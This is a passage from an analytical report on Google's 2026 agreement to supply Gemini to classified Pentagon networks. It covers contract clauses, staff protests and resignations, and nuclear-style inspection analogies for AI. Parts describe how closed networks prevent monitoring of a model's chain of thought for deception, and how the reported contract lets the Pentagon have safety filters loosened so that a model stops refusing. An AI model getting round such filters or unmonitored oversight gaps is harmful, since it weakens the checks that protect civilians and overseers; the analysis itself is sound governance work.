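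The Pentagon's first large use of Gemini, however, was mostly for paperwork. On 9 December 2025 it opened GenAI.mil, a website that gives its staff access to commercial AI models, starting with Gemini. Google Cloud (2025) said the service would be available to 3 million civilian and military personnel for unclassified work, and that the department's data would never be used to train Google's public models. Its examples included summarising policy handbooks, extracting key terms from contract documents and, closer to military operations, writing "detailed risk assessments for operational planning".

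Google and the Department of Defense described the same product very differently. Pichai spoke of "administrative efficiency", while the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said in a release from the War Department (2025) that the department was "pushing all of our chips in on artificial intelligence as a fighting force". The War Department is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.

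On 10 March 2026 Google added Agent Designer, which lets staff build agents by describing a task in ordinary language. *Gemini for Government* (Kelly, 2026) lists examples such as drafting action items after a meeting and breaking a project into steps. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said the department was starting with unclassified networks because most users were there, "and then we'll get to classified and top secret". *Google to Provide Pentagon With AI Agents for Unclassified Work* (Bloomberg, 2026) reported that he was in talks with Google about expanding to those networks.

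GenAI.mil has attracted many users, but the figures are less informative than they look. Kelly reported more than a million unique users in just over a month. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* put the total at over 1.3 million after five months. In June, *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026) described the 1.5 million as "daily users", but this is probably also a cumulative total, since the official count of everyone who had ever used the site was 1.3 million in May. The later figures also include people who used ChatGPT or Grok, which the Pentagon added to the site, as Lopez announced in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*.

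The figures also do not show how much the staff gained. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told CNBC that Gemini was saving "thousands of man hours on a weekly basis", according to Android Authority's *Google is back in the defense business* (2026). If a saving of 9,000 hours a week were spread over 1.3 million people, each would save about 25 seconds a week. Stanley was presumably speaking loosely, but the Pentagon has published little better evidence.

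### How much anyone knows about the classified agreement

In April 2026 The Information reported that Google was negotiating to put Gemini on classified networks, citing two people with direct knowledge of the talks. The parties signed at 4 p.m. on Monday 27 April, a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg (*Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work*, 2026). Hundreds of employees had asked Pichai that day to refuse.

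A Pentagon official confirmed the deal to Bloomberg, and Google confirmed that it had amended its contract to include API access. The API lets the Pentagon's own programs send requests to Gemini, so the Pentagon doesn't have to rely on a chat window that Google designed.

The contract does not appear to be public. Its reported wording comes from The Information, which relied on a person familiar with the matter, and most other outlets repeat that account. Some of it has independent support. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) cites a second source who confirmed the phrase "all lawful use", and the Pentagon later announced that the models were for "lawful operational use". Google's public statement closely resembles the reported clause on surveillance and weapons. The reported clauses on vetoes and safety filters rest only on The Information's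 source.

It is also unclear which contract Google amended. The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon* reported that a Google Public Sector spokesperson described the deal as an extension of a November agreement, while eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* (2026) called it an amendment to the $200 million contract. Both could be right if the November agreement was an order placed under the July award, but neither article explains the connection.

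### What each clause obliges anyone to do

The Pentagon may use Gemini for "any lawful government purpose". Google must therefore supply the model for everything the law allows, and the Pentagon accepts no limits beyond the laws that already bound it. Those laws are not very strict on the most disputed uses. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) wrote to Hegseth in July that no law prohibits the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons in war, and that it regularly buys large commercial datasets containing Americans' personal data.

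The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires them to be designed so that commanders can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department can rewrite the directive without approval from Congress or Google, and Warren asked Hegseth whether he planned to do so.

The agreement reportedly has a sentence on domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, which ends with the qualification "without appropriate human oversight". Under that sentence, Gemini "is not intended for, and should not be used for" such purposes. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, thinks this phrase has no legal weight. In his view, it means that such use would be unwelcome, but the Pentagon would not breach the contract by going ahead. A contract would normally forbid something by stating that the customer "shall not" do it. Bullock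 was commenting on quoted phrases, so another passage may give them more force.

Even a binding version would leave "appropriate" undefined, as Google's AI Principles do. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, pointed out that appropriate oversight need not put a human between identifying a target and the order to fire, The Decoder reported. Cameron Chell, who runs the drone maker Draganfly, told Military.com that the United States had settled on "man on the loop" because adversaries using AI decide so quickly. The term usually means that a person supervises a system and can intervene, but doesn't approve each step. Chell added that a human would still make the final decision, according to *Google DeepMind Engineers Quit Over Military AI* (Dennis, 2026). He sells military drones and does not speak for the Pentagon, but his two remarks show how easily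 people can use the same words for different arrangements.

The clause has two other gaps. The word "domestic" leaves out surveillance of people in other countries, including Britain, where DeepMind is based. The phrase about oversight comes at the end of the sentence, so it could apply to weapons alone or to surveillance as well. If it applies to both, the clause would allow mass surveillance of Americans with appropriate oversight.

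According to The Information, Google proposed this language during the negotiations, and its proposal covered targeting as well as weapons. This is some evidence that Google wanted limits, although if Bullock is right, it did not get any that it could enforce.

The agreement also does not give Google "any right to control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making". This clause imposes no obligations, but it means Google could not cite the passage on autonomous weapons to stop an operation that the government considered lawful. Because the clause covers only lawful decisions, Google could still object to an illegal order. It would first have to learn of the order and then persuade someone with authority that it was illegal. The published extracts do not show whether Google could end the contract early or decline to renew it.

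The clause on safety settings is the only one of the four that clearly requires Google to do some work. Schoon, in *Google’s updated Pentagon deal uses Gemini for ‘any lawful government purpose’*, quotes The Information's report that Google must "assist in adjusting its AI safety settings and filters at the government's request". Filters are checks that block certain requests or answers. A military customer has good reasons to want some of them changed, because a filter that stops a member of the public from asking how a bomb works would also stop a soldier who has to defuse one. But on a closed network, filters are among the few limits that keep working when nobody at Google is watching. The reported wording does not mention any adjustments that Google may refuse to make.

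By comparison, OpenAI says its Pentagon contract lets it keep full discretion over its safety mechanisms. Anthropic lost its place as a supplier after insisting on explicit bans on autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance.

Google replied that the deal extended an existing agreement and that the company remained committed to the "consensus" against those uses without appropriate human oversight. The deal was formally an extension, but in practice Gemini would now handle secret material, where Google has fewer ways to check how it is used. The stated commitment covers what Google thinks customers should do, but does not include a promise to withdraw the model from a customer who does otherwise.

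### A targeting request on a classified network

Suppose an intelligence officer uses a Pentagon program that sends requests to Gemini on a classified network. The officer asks Gemini to rank 40 buildings by how likely they are to hold missiles, based on a week of surveillance reports. The officer then passes the list to a commander, who decides which buildings to strike.

| | Who could see the request | Who could refuse it | Who could object afterwards |
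|---|---|---|---|
| Officer and commander | Both | Either, at any time before the strike | Either, through the chain of command |
| Military lawyers and investigators | Those whom the command consults, or who can read its records | Lawyers can advise against a strike, but the commander decides | Both, if records survive |
| Google | Probably nobody, except perhaps engineers with security clearance | Nobody, if the use is lawful | Executives, if they found out, but without a veto |
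| Congress | Members or staff whom the Pentagon briefs | Nobody, in the individual case | Committees, through inquiries, budgets or new laws |

Gemini might decline to answer because of its training or a filter. The officer's superiors could then ask Google to help adjust the filter, which Google has reportedly agreed to do. Google would learn that the department wanted fewer refusals of a certain kind, but not necessarily which buildings or war the officer had asked about.

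If Google ran the equipment, it might also see how much computing power the network used, but not what the network was used for, such as whether it was listing targets or spare parts. Andreas Kirsch, a researcher who resigned from DeepMind in October, said the company appeared to have little ability to monitor its systems after delivery, according to Mint's *Google DeepMind Pentagon AI contract resignations*. Engineers with clearance might know more, but they could not freely tell their managers. In Israel, Google set up a team of cleared employees to receive government information that the team could not share with the rest of the company.

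Whether the request conflicts with the agreement depends on what the commander does next. If the commander compares each building with the original reports, most people would call that appropriate oversight. If the commander approves the list without checking it, a human has still made the decision. Axios reported that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants Congress to guarantee human operators at least five seconds to consider an AI weapon's decision. That would prevent instant approval, but a commander could still approve all 40 strikes in three minutes and 20 seconds, which is too little time to read the evidence.

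If a strike killed civilians, investigators might find that the ranking was wrong. Google could then complain, refuse new contracts or improve the model. It could not have intervened earlier, and it might learn of the error only if the Pentagon or a journalist told it.

### Eight suppliers

On 1 May 2026, four days after Google signed, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on Level 6 and Level 7 networks. The companies were SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The Pentagon said the models would help staff combine data, understand a situation and make decisions in "complex operational environments". It listed warfighting first among the three areas of its AI strategy. The announcement mentioned no limits on surveillance or autonomous weapons.

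Some companies were already under contract and others were still finalising the details of their agreements, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense (*Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI*, 2026). The Pentagon did not state when the models would be available or what it would pay. The announcement therefore shows that Google had an agreement for classified use, but not that anyone was using Gemini on a classified network that day.

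Michael said it would be "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner". Having eight suppliers makes each easier to replace, which weakens any threat by Google to withdraw. Google can also turn down a particular task more easily, because a refusal would be less likely to leave the armed forces without help.

### The work Google declined

Google has turned down at least one military project since it dropped the pledge. It withdrew from the drone-swarm contest after an ethics review. Its entry had been among the successful ones, and it left on 11 February 2026, a few weeks after submitting it, according to Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026). Google cited a lack of resources, and a spokesperson said it wanted to concentrate on projects "where our models are most effective", according to BGR's *Google Stopped Its Campaign To Build America's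 Next-Gen Drone Swarms*.

These explanations could all be true. For example, a review might have raised objections that made the project look like a poor use of engineers. Whatever the reason, Google acted when it had the most control, before it had built anything. The April agreement doesn't give it the same opportunity before each new use. The reported terms would not clearly allow Google to stop another contractor from connecting Gemini to a drone swarm through the API, provided the use was lawful and the Pentagon considered the human oversight appropriate.

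### From July to December 2026

Members of Congress had trouble finding out what the Pentagon had signed. Warren complained on 6 July that, despite earlier requests, the department had disclosed only that the contracts allowed lawful operational use on classified systems. She gave it until 20 July to provide the full text of all eight agreements and to say whether their terms were identical and whether it used AI to select targets. Warren is a critic of the administration, but the Pentagon had published little about the contracts.

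The Intercept sued to obtain records about the military's relationship with Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and Biddle (2026) drew on them in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. Outsiders can therefore get some of the records, but a lawsuit is a slow way to check on a model that Google may update every few months.

In October, as more researchers resigned, the BBC reported terms that broadly matched The Information's account. In the BBC's version, the passage on autonomous weapons also covers target selection and requires "appropriate human oversight and control". If that is accurate, Google kept the reference to targeting that it had asked for in the negotiations. The passage would then cover the request about the 40 buildings, although the Pentagon could still meet the requirement with a commander's approval.

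Google told the BBC that it uses "a consistent process" to review public-sector contracts against its acceptable-use policies and AI Principles. As described, this process covers the contracts themselves, while critics are worried about how the technology is used after they are signed. Military.com asked Google about its military work for an article published on 1 December, but the company did not respond, Dennis reported. By then, neither Google nor the Pentagon appeared to have described any military operation that had used Gemini on a classified network.

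## Staff objections and management's replies

Google's researchers can refuse to build its products, or resign, without first persuading a court or regulator. In 2018 their protest led Google to end its part in Project Maven, a military programme. Since 2024 they have tried letters, a union and resignations, but Google is not known to have given up a military contract in response.

### The letter of May 2024

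Nearly 200 DeepMind employees, about 5 per cent of the staff, signed a letter dated 16 May 2024 urging the company to end its military contracts, according to TechRadar's *Google DeepMind workers protest over US military and defense contracts*. They argued that the work violated the AI Principles, which still contained the pledge. They wanted management to investigate whether armed forces were using DeepMind's technology, cut off any that were, and create an internal body to prevent such use.

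Signing carried some risk, because Google had fired dozens of employees earlier that year after protests over its Israeli contract. *موظفو DeepMind يحتجون على عقود جوجل مع جهات عسكرية* (البوابة التقنية, 2024) reports that four signatories told TIME they had received no meaningful answer by August. Google told TIME that it followed its principles and that the Israeli contract did not cover sensitive or weapons-related work. One signatory called Google's statement "so specifically unspecific" that it explained nothing. Less than nine months after the letter, Google deleted the clauses the signatories had relied on, so staff could no longer make the same argument. No published evidence shows that the letter prompted the deletion.

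### The letter of April 2026

On 27 April 2026 more than 600 employees signed a letter asking Pichai to refuse all classified work for the Pentagon. They came from DeepMind, Google Cloud and other divisions, and included more than 20 directors and vice presidents, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). A week later the letter had about a thousand signatures, according to one unnamed researcher cited in Nolan's *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026).

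*Google staff urge chief executive to block US military AI use* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that one person involved in the letter claimed "almost total consensus" within DeepMind against the programme. The number of signatures doesn't establish that. If 200 people were 5 per cent of DeepMind in 2024, it had about 4,000 staff, so even a thousand signatures, all from DeepMind, would have represented a quarter of its staff, though some who agreed may have been afraid to sign.

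The signatories wrote that AI systems "can centralize power" and "do make mistakes", according to Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026). They were especially worried about lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Google would be unable to monitor how the armed forces used Gemini on a classified network, so it could not detect or stop such uses. They concluded that Google could be sure of avoiding association with these harms only if it chose "to reject any classified workloads", according to the letter as quoted in IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*.

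Google signed the agreement that afternoon. *Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest* (Miller, 2026) reports that Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, defended it to staff the next day. Google also told employees in a memo that it "proudly" worked with the US military and would continue to do so. The researcher who spoke to Nolan said the memo did not explicitly acknowledge the new agreement and that many colleagues had never heard of it.

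### Is refusal the only safeguard?

The letter's first premise, that Google would be unable to see what the Pentagon did with Gemini, is probably right. Management replied that Google was providing only "API access", on industry-standard terms, which it called "a responsible approach to supporting national security". With an ordinary API, customers send their requests to the supplier's computers, where the supplier can check them for misuse. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Alex Turner guessed that Google would instead deliver servers to run Gemini inside the military's closed network. He had no inside knowledge, but his guess fits the isolation that secret networks require.

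Turner also pointed out that Google would be unable to monitor the model's behaviour on a closed network. Developers can look for signs of deception by reading a model's "chain of thought", the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Somebody in the military would have to do this instead, and he doubted that anyone there had the training. The signatories worried mainly about how soldiers would use Gemini, but without monitoring it is also harder to notice when a model malfunctions or misleads its users.

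Refusing classified work would not remove every connection between Google and military harm. Pentagon staff were already using Gemini for unclassified work, including risk assessments for operations, and Israel had wide rights to use Google's services. Refusal also might not protect anyone, because OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms and could supply a model for the same task. Google would also have to turn down classified work that most of the signatories might approve of, such as defending military networks against hackers. Turner signed the letter although he thought a ban on all classified contracts drew the line in the wrong place, which he considered better than having no line.

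Instead of refusing, Google could in principle have had an auditor with security clearance check how the Pentagon used Gemini and report any breach without revealing military secrets. But the Pentagon would have had to agree, and it was insisting on access for all lawful uses. It had just broken with Anthropic over similar limits. Chatham House's *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) took that dispute as a sign of how far the administration would go to make technology companies comply. The signatories were therefore wrong that refusal is always the only safeguard, but close to right about the choice Google faced that April.

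### Turner's framework

Turner worked on AI safety at DeepMind for more than two years, resigned in June 2026 and published his account on 15 July. He did not quote private conversations without permission, and told readers that they could not verify his descriptions and should weigh them accordingly. He is the only source for most of what follows about management's conduct, though the framework is public.

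In 25 pages Turner proposed two standards for AI that a company supplies to government bodies with coercive powers:

- Nobody may use the AI in a system that selects and attacks targets unless a human has appropriate control over each attack. A neutral auditor, chosen by both sides, would check compliance. Missile defence, logistics and research would be exempt.
- Nobody may use the AI to turn bulk data into intelligence on individuals who are not already specific subjects of an investigation. This would protect foreigners as well as Americans.

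If a government demanded "all lawful use", the company would ask for the legal memoranda explaining why each intended use was lawful, and then decide which uses to support. A seven-member review body, with two seats for Google Cloud, would advise on contracts and could delay a contract by at most ten days. Pichai could overrule the body, but a yearly report to the company's AI staff would disclose it.

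The framework is more practical than the letter because it would let Google do a good deal of classified work. It still uses the word "appropriate", but narrows its meaning by requiring control over each attack. Its main weakness is that the company's chief scientist would appoint the review body. Turner designed that role for Jeff Dean, who did not take it up when they met in March.

On 1 April Turner sent the framework to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. By Turner's account, neither answered his first message. One later referred him to more junior colleagues, who liked the idea but said he would not hear back for months. Turner warned that the Pentagon had given its AI contractors until 8 July to accept "any lawful use", and offered to fly from San Francisco to London to answer questions. He got no reply, and Google signed 26 days after he first wrote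 to Hassabis.

Turner allowed that a legitimate complication he did not know about might have caused the delay. For instance, the policy staff may have been busy with Google's own proposed wording on weapons and targeting, which The Information reported. That would not explain why nobody told him. He also wrote that senior managers assured him throughout March that Google would not sign an "all lawful use" deal. If so, they either misjudged their leaders or were trying to calm him. Turner accepted that the Pentagon would have rejected his framework, but argued that Google could then have walked away.

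His campaign may have affected the Pentagon more than Google. In late February he organised a petition from about 250 DeepMind and research staff, asking Dean to stop any deal that lacked limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance. In March Dean and other Google employees signed a court brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon. The New York Times then reported, from sources independent of Turner, that the brief had added to some officials' fears that Google might back out of military work, as it had in 2018. The officials' doubts delayed the agreement by a few weeks at most.

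### Management's case

Turner writes in a heading that Hassabis insists the AI Principles "haven't changed". Hassabis's actual words, in an April 2025 interview with Perrigo, were "Nothing's changed about our principles". The interview took place two months after Google deleted the pledge and a year before the classified agreement, so he was not defending that agreement.

Hassabis said the fundamental principle had always been that benefits must "substantially outweigh the risk of harm", and that Google still had to respect international law and human rights. Both versions of the principles included that test, but the 2018 version also listed things Google would not do regardless of the benefits. Turner objects that people commit to a principle in advance so that they cannot talk themselves out of it later. The principles did change under that definition, which is the more useful one for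 an employee deciding whether to trust a promise.

Hassabis also defended government work on commercial grounds, telling Perrigo that it helps Google work with other regulated industries, such as banking and health care. Neither this argument nor his argument about defending democratic values shows that Google had to accept every lawful use.

Google's next defence is that people will oversee the AI. Sarah Shoker, a former head of OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the BBC that when AI selects hundreds of targets in a short time, an operator can hardly check them for errors (republished as Kahawatungu's *Google staff resign in backlash over its AI contracts with military*). She was describing a general danger of such systems and did not claim that Gemini was selecting targets.

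Hassabis's best argument for staying is that he can influence decisions from inside. According to Transformer, which published a shorter version of Turner's essay, Hassabis told his biographer that he first wanted to make safety "trustless", meaning not dependent on anyone's good intentions. After Google refused to give DeepMind a separate structure, he decided to build trust with Google's leaders so he would be "at the table" when a safety question came up. He doubted that a governance board would do the right thing in a crisis, and thought rules written years ahead would probably set the wrong limits.

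Turner replies that an executive faces the same crisis as a board, but also has shares in the company and friendships to protect. He also asks what taking part in the decisions has achieved, since the April agreement contains no binding limit on weapons or surveillance. Hassabis may have privately prevented something worse, but outsiders cannot know, which is a weakness of any safeguard that depends on one person's influence.

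Turner says another DeepMind researcher, Andreas Kirsch, independently reached a similar conclusion in an essay called "Trust is not Governance". Kirsch resigned in October and told the BBC that Google's oversight was "not sufficient or meaningful enough" for classified military work or for developing superintelligence safely. He also complained that Google seemed to have no right to veto what the Pentagon did. If he is right on both counts, oversight has to bind both laboratories and states, because a stricter review board at Google could not control the Pentagon once it had the model, and a law that restrained only the Pentagon would not affect how Google builds its next one.

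### The union in London

On 5 May 2026 staff in London asked Google to recognise two unions, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite. Recognition would cover about 1,000 people, according to Fortune (2026). Middle East Eye reported that 98 per cent had voted in favour, while Google said there had been "no vote to unionize". Both statements can be true, because the vote was only among CWU members at DeepMind.

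The employees wanted Google to:

- end the use of its AI by Israel and the US military
- restore the commitment not to build AI weapons or surveillance tools
- create an independent ethics body
- let individuals refuse work on moral grounds.

On 20 May, Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but offered talks through ACAS, Britain's public conciliation service, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). The CWU welcomed the offer. In October, Paul's *Google faces exodus after AI workers resign over tech giant's military contracts* repeated the demands but mentioned no agreement.

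According to Google, the request was to bargain over "pay, hours and holiday", the same subjects that a British employer must negotiate if the authorities order it to recognise a union. Recognition alone would therefore not oblige Google to discuss its contract with the Pentagon. Of the four demands, the right to refuse work on moral grounds is the closest to an ordinary employment matter, so it may be the easiest to win. It would spare employees who used it from acting against their consciences, but Google could give the work to someone else.

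A recognised union would still help staff organise, and might make a strike more credible. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who helped organise a demonstration outside the London office in February, later said, "We should have gone on strike this year," according to HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*.

### The resignations

Four people are publicly known to have resigned over Google's military work between June and October 2026. Turner left in June, according to Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military*. TechRadar reported that René Mayrhofer, a director of Android security who did not work at DeepMind, told colleagues the same month that his resignation had become "unavoidable". He argued that the US government had repeatedly broken international law while claiming to act lawfully, so a contract for "any lawful purpose" did not reassure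 him.

Kirsch and Liguori followed in October. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, stressed that Liguori was objecting to current contracts, not a hypothetical AI catastrophe. Liguori had worked on sending power through electricity grids more efficiently. The BBC spoke to others who had left or were leaving, but gave no total. This list excludes Dean, who left in August, because he has not publicly linked his departure to the Pentagon.

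Google told the BBC that it has channels for employees to raise concerns "safely" and policies against retaliation. Liguori said people were nevertheless afraid. She spoke out even though, she said, her contract barred her from criticising Google for the rest of her life. Employees may also raise concerns safely through internal channels without changing anything, as happened with the 2024 letter.

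Resignations can also weaken later protests, because the people who care most have left. One current DeepMind employee told the BBC that people starting their careers could replace those who left, in "a changing of the guard".

### Why the Maven protest succeeded

| | Project Maven, 2018 | Classified use of Gemini, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures | More than 4,000 | More than 600 on the day, later perhaps 1,000 |
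| Resignations | About a dozen, or dozens, depending on the report | Four named by October, and some unnamed |
| Stage of the contract | Already running, with a renewal to decide | Signed on the day of the letter |
| Google's published policy | No AI Principles yet | Pledge removed the year before |
| Cost of refusing | A contract reportedly worth $9 million | Possible retaliation against a much larger business |
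| Result | Google did not renew | Google kept the agreement |

TechRepublic's *Google's AI pact with Pentagon sparks resignations, highlighting leadership disconnect* gives the lower figure for resignations in 2018. The success was also limited, because the Pentagon carried on without Google. The BBC reported that Palantir, a defence software company, now builds the Maven system, which uses models from several leading AI companies to help staff select targets.

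One explanation for the different results is that technology workers have lost bargaining power. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, told the reporter Beatrice Nolan that layoffs had weakened staff and that companies hoped AI might replace engineers. She said Google had also learned from Maven and closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. These changes would help explain why fewer people signed in 2026, but not why Google agreed to such weak terms, since the researchers who build Gemini are among the hardest employees in the industry to replace.

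Timing also mattered. In 2018 the protesters had weeks to press Google before it decided whether to renew a contract, and Google could satisfy them by letting the contract expire. In 2026 staff sent their letter hours before Google signed, and Google would then have had to break publicly with the Pentagon to satisfy them. But an earlier letter might not have worked either, because senior managers had known of the staff's objections since February.

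Refusing had become much riskier. After Anthropic held to its limits, the Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk" and told defence contractors to stop using its products. Google was selling far more to the government than it had in 2018 and was also facing competition cases. The AI scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023, suggested in 2025 that the company had dropped its pledge out of fear of the administration, though he said he was speculating. Fear of retaliation is a plausible reason for signing, but Google has never cited it.

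Management had also changed its mind about military work. The Next Web listed the steps Google had taken since Maven, from the Pentagon cloud contract to the removal of its pledge not to develop AI for weapons. The 2026 protesters were therefore asking Google to reverse a strategy that had not existed in 2018, when staff objected to a small project.

OpenAI's experience suggests that pressure could still win concessions. Its Pentagon deal in February led to staff protests, a senior resignation and a boycott by some ChatGPT customers. Sam Altman apologised and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of the deal. The lawyer Charlie Bullock told Nolan that OpenAI's contract appeared to guarantee some protection against domestic surveillance that Google's lacked, although OpenAI had published only a small part of the text. Both companies dealt with the Pentagon and hired from the same labour market,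 but OpenAI also faced pressure from customers, and Google's deal attracted less public attention.

Most of the difference is probably because Google had more to lose by refusing and its management supported military work. The protest was smaller because staff had lost power, but even 4,000 signatures probably would not have changed the decision in 2026. Turner had thought from the start that petitions would fail and that Pichai would listen only if a few people he could not easily replace were ready to leave. Pichai tried over several meetings to keep Dean that summer, which suggests that a threat to leave would have influenced him. Nobody is publicly known to have made such a threat before Google signed.

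## Whether an international body could inspect a military supplier

Google kept its classified agreement despite the protests, so an international body of the kind Hassabis wants would have to deal with a company that supplies secret military networks. The IAEA has a similar problem when it inspects civilian nuclear plants in the United States, which also makes nuclear weapons. It has three ways of working near military secrets without seeing them, and each has a rough counterpart in AI.

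### Leaving sites off the list

The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require the United States, as a recognised nuclear-weapon state, to accept inspections. President Johnson offered them anyway in 1967, to show countries such as Germany and Japan that inspections would not put their nuclear industries at a commercial disadvantage. The resulting "voluntary offer" agreement, INFCIRC/288, dates from 1977 and took effect in 1980.

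Under its agreement with the IAEA, which the Federation of American Scientists has put online, the United States gives the agency a list of its nuclear facilities, excluding any associated with activities of "direct national security significance". The agency chooses which listed facilities to inspect and uses the same procedures there as in countries without nuclear weapons. The United States can later remove a facility from the list by notifying the agency, and in exceptional circumstances it need not give advance notice. It can also move nuclear material out of a listed facility after notifying the agency.

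This protects secrets because inspectors never enter the buildings that hold them. The agency can confirm that material in a listed plant stayed there or left openly, but it cannot track what the United States does with the material afterwards or what it holds elsewhere. Other countries can accept this gap because the treaty already recognizes that the United States has nuclear weapons. The inspections were meant to set an example, and nobody relies on them to detect American weapons.

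For AI, the United States would list the data centres where Google trains and runs its commercial models, and leave out those on classified networks. Google could easily accept this. But the arrangement would serve a different purpose, because an AI inspectorate would exist largely to check the United States and China. If both governments could exclude whatever they considered a security matter, neither would learn what it most wanted to know about the other.

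The right to remove a site from inspection would be even more damaging. The US government might decide that the data centre training the next Gemini had direct national security significance, and inspectors could then no longer inspect the training run. This is quite plausible after the Trump administration's freeze on Anthropic's best models.

### Letting inspectors in but covering the equipment

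The IAEA's Additional Protocol gives inspectors wider access, and the United States signed its own version in 1998. The US State Department (2002), in *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*, explained to the Senate how "managed access" would protect sensitive places. The hosts may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit the samples inspectors take, and in exceptional cases may admit only individual inspectors to part of a site. The agency must usually give at least 24 hours' notice, but two hours can be enough if its inspectors are already at the site.

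Any state with such a protocol can limit inspectors' access to protect commercial secrets, for example. States without nuclear weapons may not do this to protect national security activities, but the United States may. The State Department expected this exception to help where civilian and security work shared an installation. The United States also kept the right to refuse access entirely, at its "sole discretion", and planned to stop inspectors from taking environmental samples at current or former weapons sites. According to the department, the IAEA "knows and accepts" that the country will have undeclared nuclear activities, including some at sites in its civilian programme.

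Managed access leaves a smaller gap than a missing site, because inspectors can at least see how large the covered area is. This would be very useful in AI. Suppose the Pentagon rents a hall inside a Google data centre. Even if Google covered the racks and switched off the screens, inspectors could still count the servers and read the electricity meter. If the hall held 500 chips, it would need about 50 years to match a training run that takes 100,000 similar chips 90 days. With 50,000 chips, it would need about six months. Inspectors could therefore rule out a secret frontier training run in the 500-chip hall without learning anything about the work done there.

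An AI inspector mainly needs to know what the computers are doing, unlike a nuclear inspector, who can examine the plutonium in the room with the computers off.

Google can avoid the shared hall by supplying its air-gapped appliance, which a customer could keep on a military base. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) advises states to keep AI facilities away from sensitive military equipment so that later inspections cause fewer security problems. Google's commercial data centres would then be easier to open to inspectors, but the classified work would be at a site that inspectors could not enter.

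### Taking material out of safeguards

The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not prohibit states without nuclear weapons from powering submarines with reactors. Under paragraph 14 of the IAEA's model safeguards agreement, also called Article 14, a state can take nuclear material out of ordinary safeguards for a military use the treaty allows. VCDNP (2021), a disarmament centre in Vienna, traces the exclusion to worries about revealing the design of naval reactors and their fuel, how far a submarine can travel before refuelling, and where it goes.

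The state must first reach an arrangement with the IAEA. Arms Control Association's *The Australia-UK-U.S. Submarine Deal* found that only Canada had invoked the paragraph, in the 1980s, and that it dropped its submarine project before reaching an arrangement.

The first real test will be Australia, which plans to acquire eight nuclear-powered submarines with British and American help under the AUKUS partnership. According to the Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, the fuel will arrive inside welded power units, and nobody could use it in a weapon without chemical processing plants that Australia does not have and will not seek. The partners may not transfer the fuel until Australia has its arrangement with the IAEA. Britain promised in its *UK right of reply on behalf of AUKUS partners to the IAEA* (2025) that inspectors would be able to verify at every stage of the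 submarines' lives that nobody had diverted the material.

Panellists whose views the IAEA circulated in *INFCIRC/1293* objected that weapon-grade uranium would pass, outside safeguards, to a non-nuclear state, which could damage the credibility of the whole safeguards system. APLN (2026), an Asia-Pacific network on nuclear policy, saw little sign after more than four years that the IAEA's member states understood the technical details. The partners may keep their promise, but outsiders cannot yet judge how they would do so.

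An AI treaty that banned some military uses and allowed others would need a similar clause. Google could train Gemini under inspection and then send a copy to a closed network, much as a supplier sends fuel to a submarine. A known quantity of fuel goes into the reactor, and inspectors can ask for it back, but they would find nothing missing after a model was copied. Reactor fuel also needs difficult processing before it can be used in a bomb, while a model that plans deliveries may be able to rank targets without modification.

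The closest thing to a welded power unit would be a sealed server that ran one approved version of Gemini and prevented anyone from copying or retraining it. Harack and colleagues list a similar idea as a subject for research, in which inspectors could verify data centres in containers before an army moved them to a secret location. Such a seal might show that nobody had altered the model, but it would not show what officers had asked it to do. The Pentagon would also have to give up some freedom to change Gemini, since its reported agreement requires Google to help adjust the model's safety settings on request.

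### Which checks work now

On-site visits are the most mature method. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection of data centres as "currently deployable", though it takes many people and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The most demanding audits, which would combine surprise visits, destructive tests of chips and constant monitoring for deception, are not yet feasible. Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), because they think physical access can often substitute for technical methods that do not exist yet.

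*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) that had not been peer reviewed, says governments could also protect whistleblowers and interview staff fairly soon. These methods need little new technology, but they fail if the people involved are loyal to the project or lie well. They are harder to use on classified work, because an employee who told a foreign inspector about it could go to prison.

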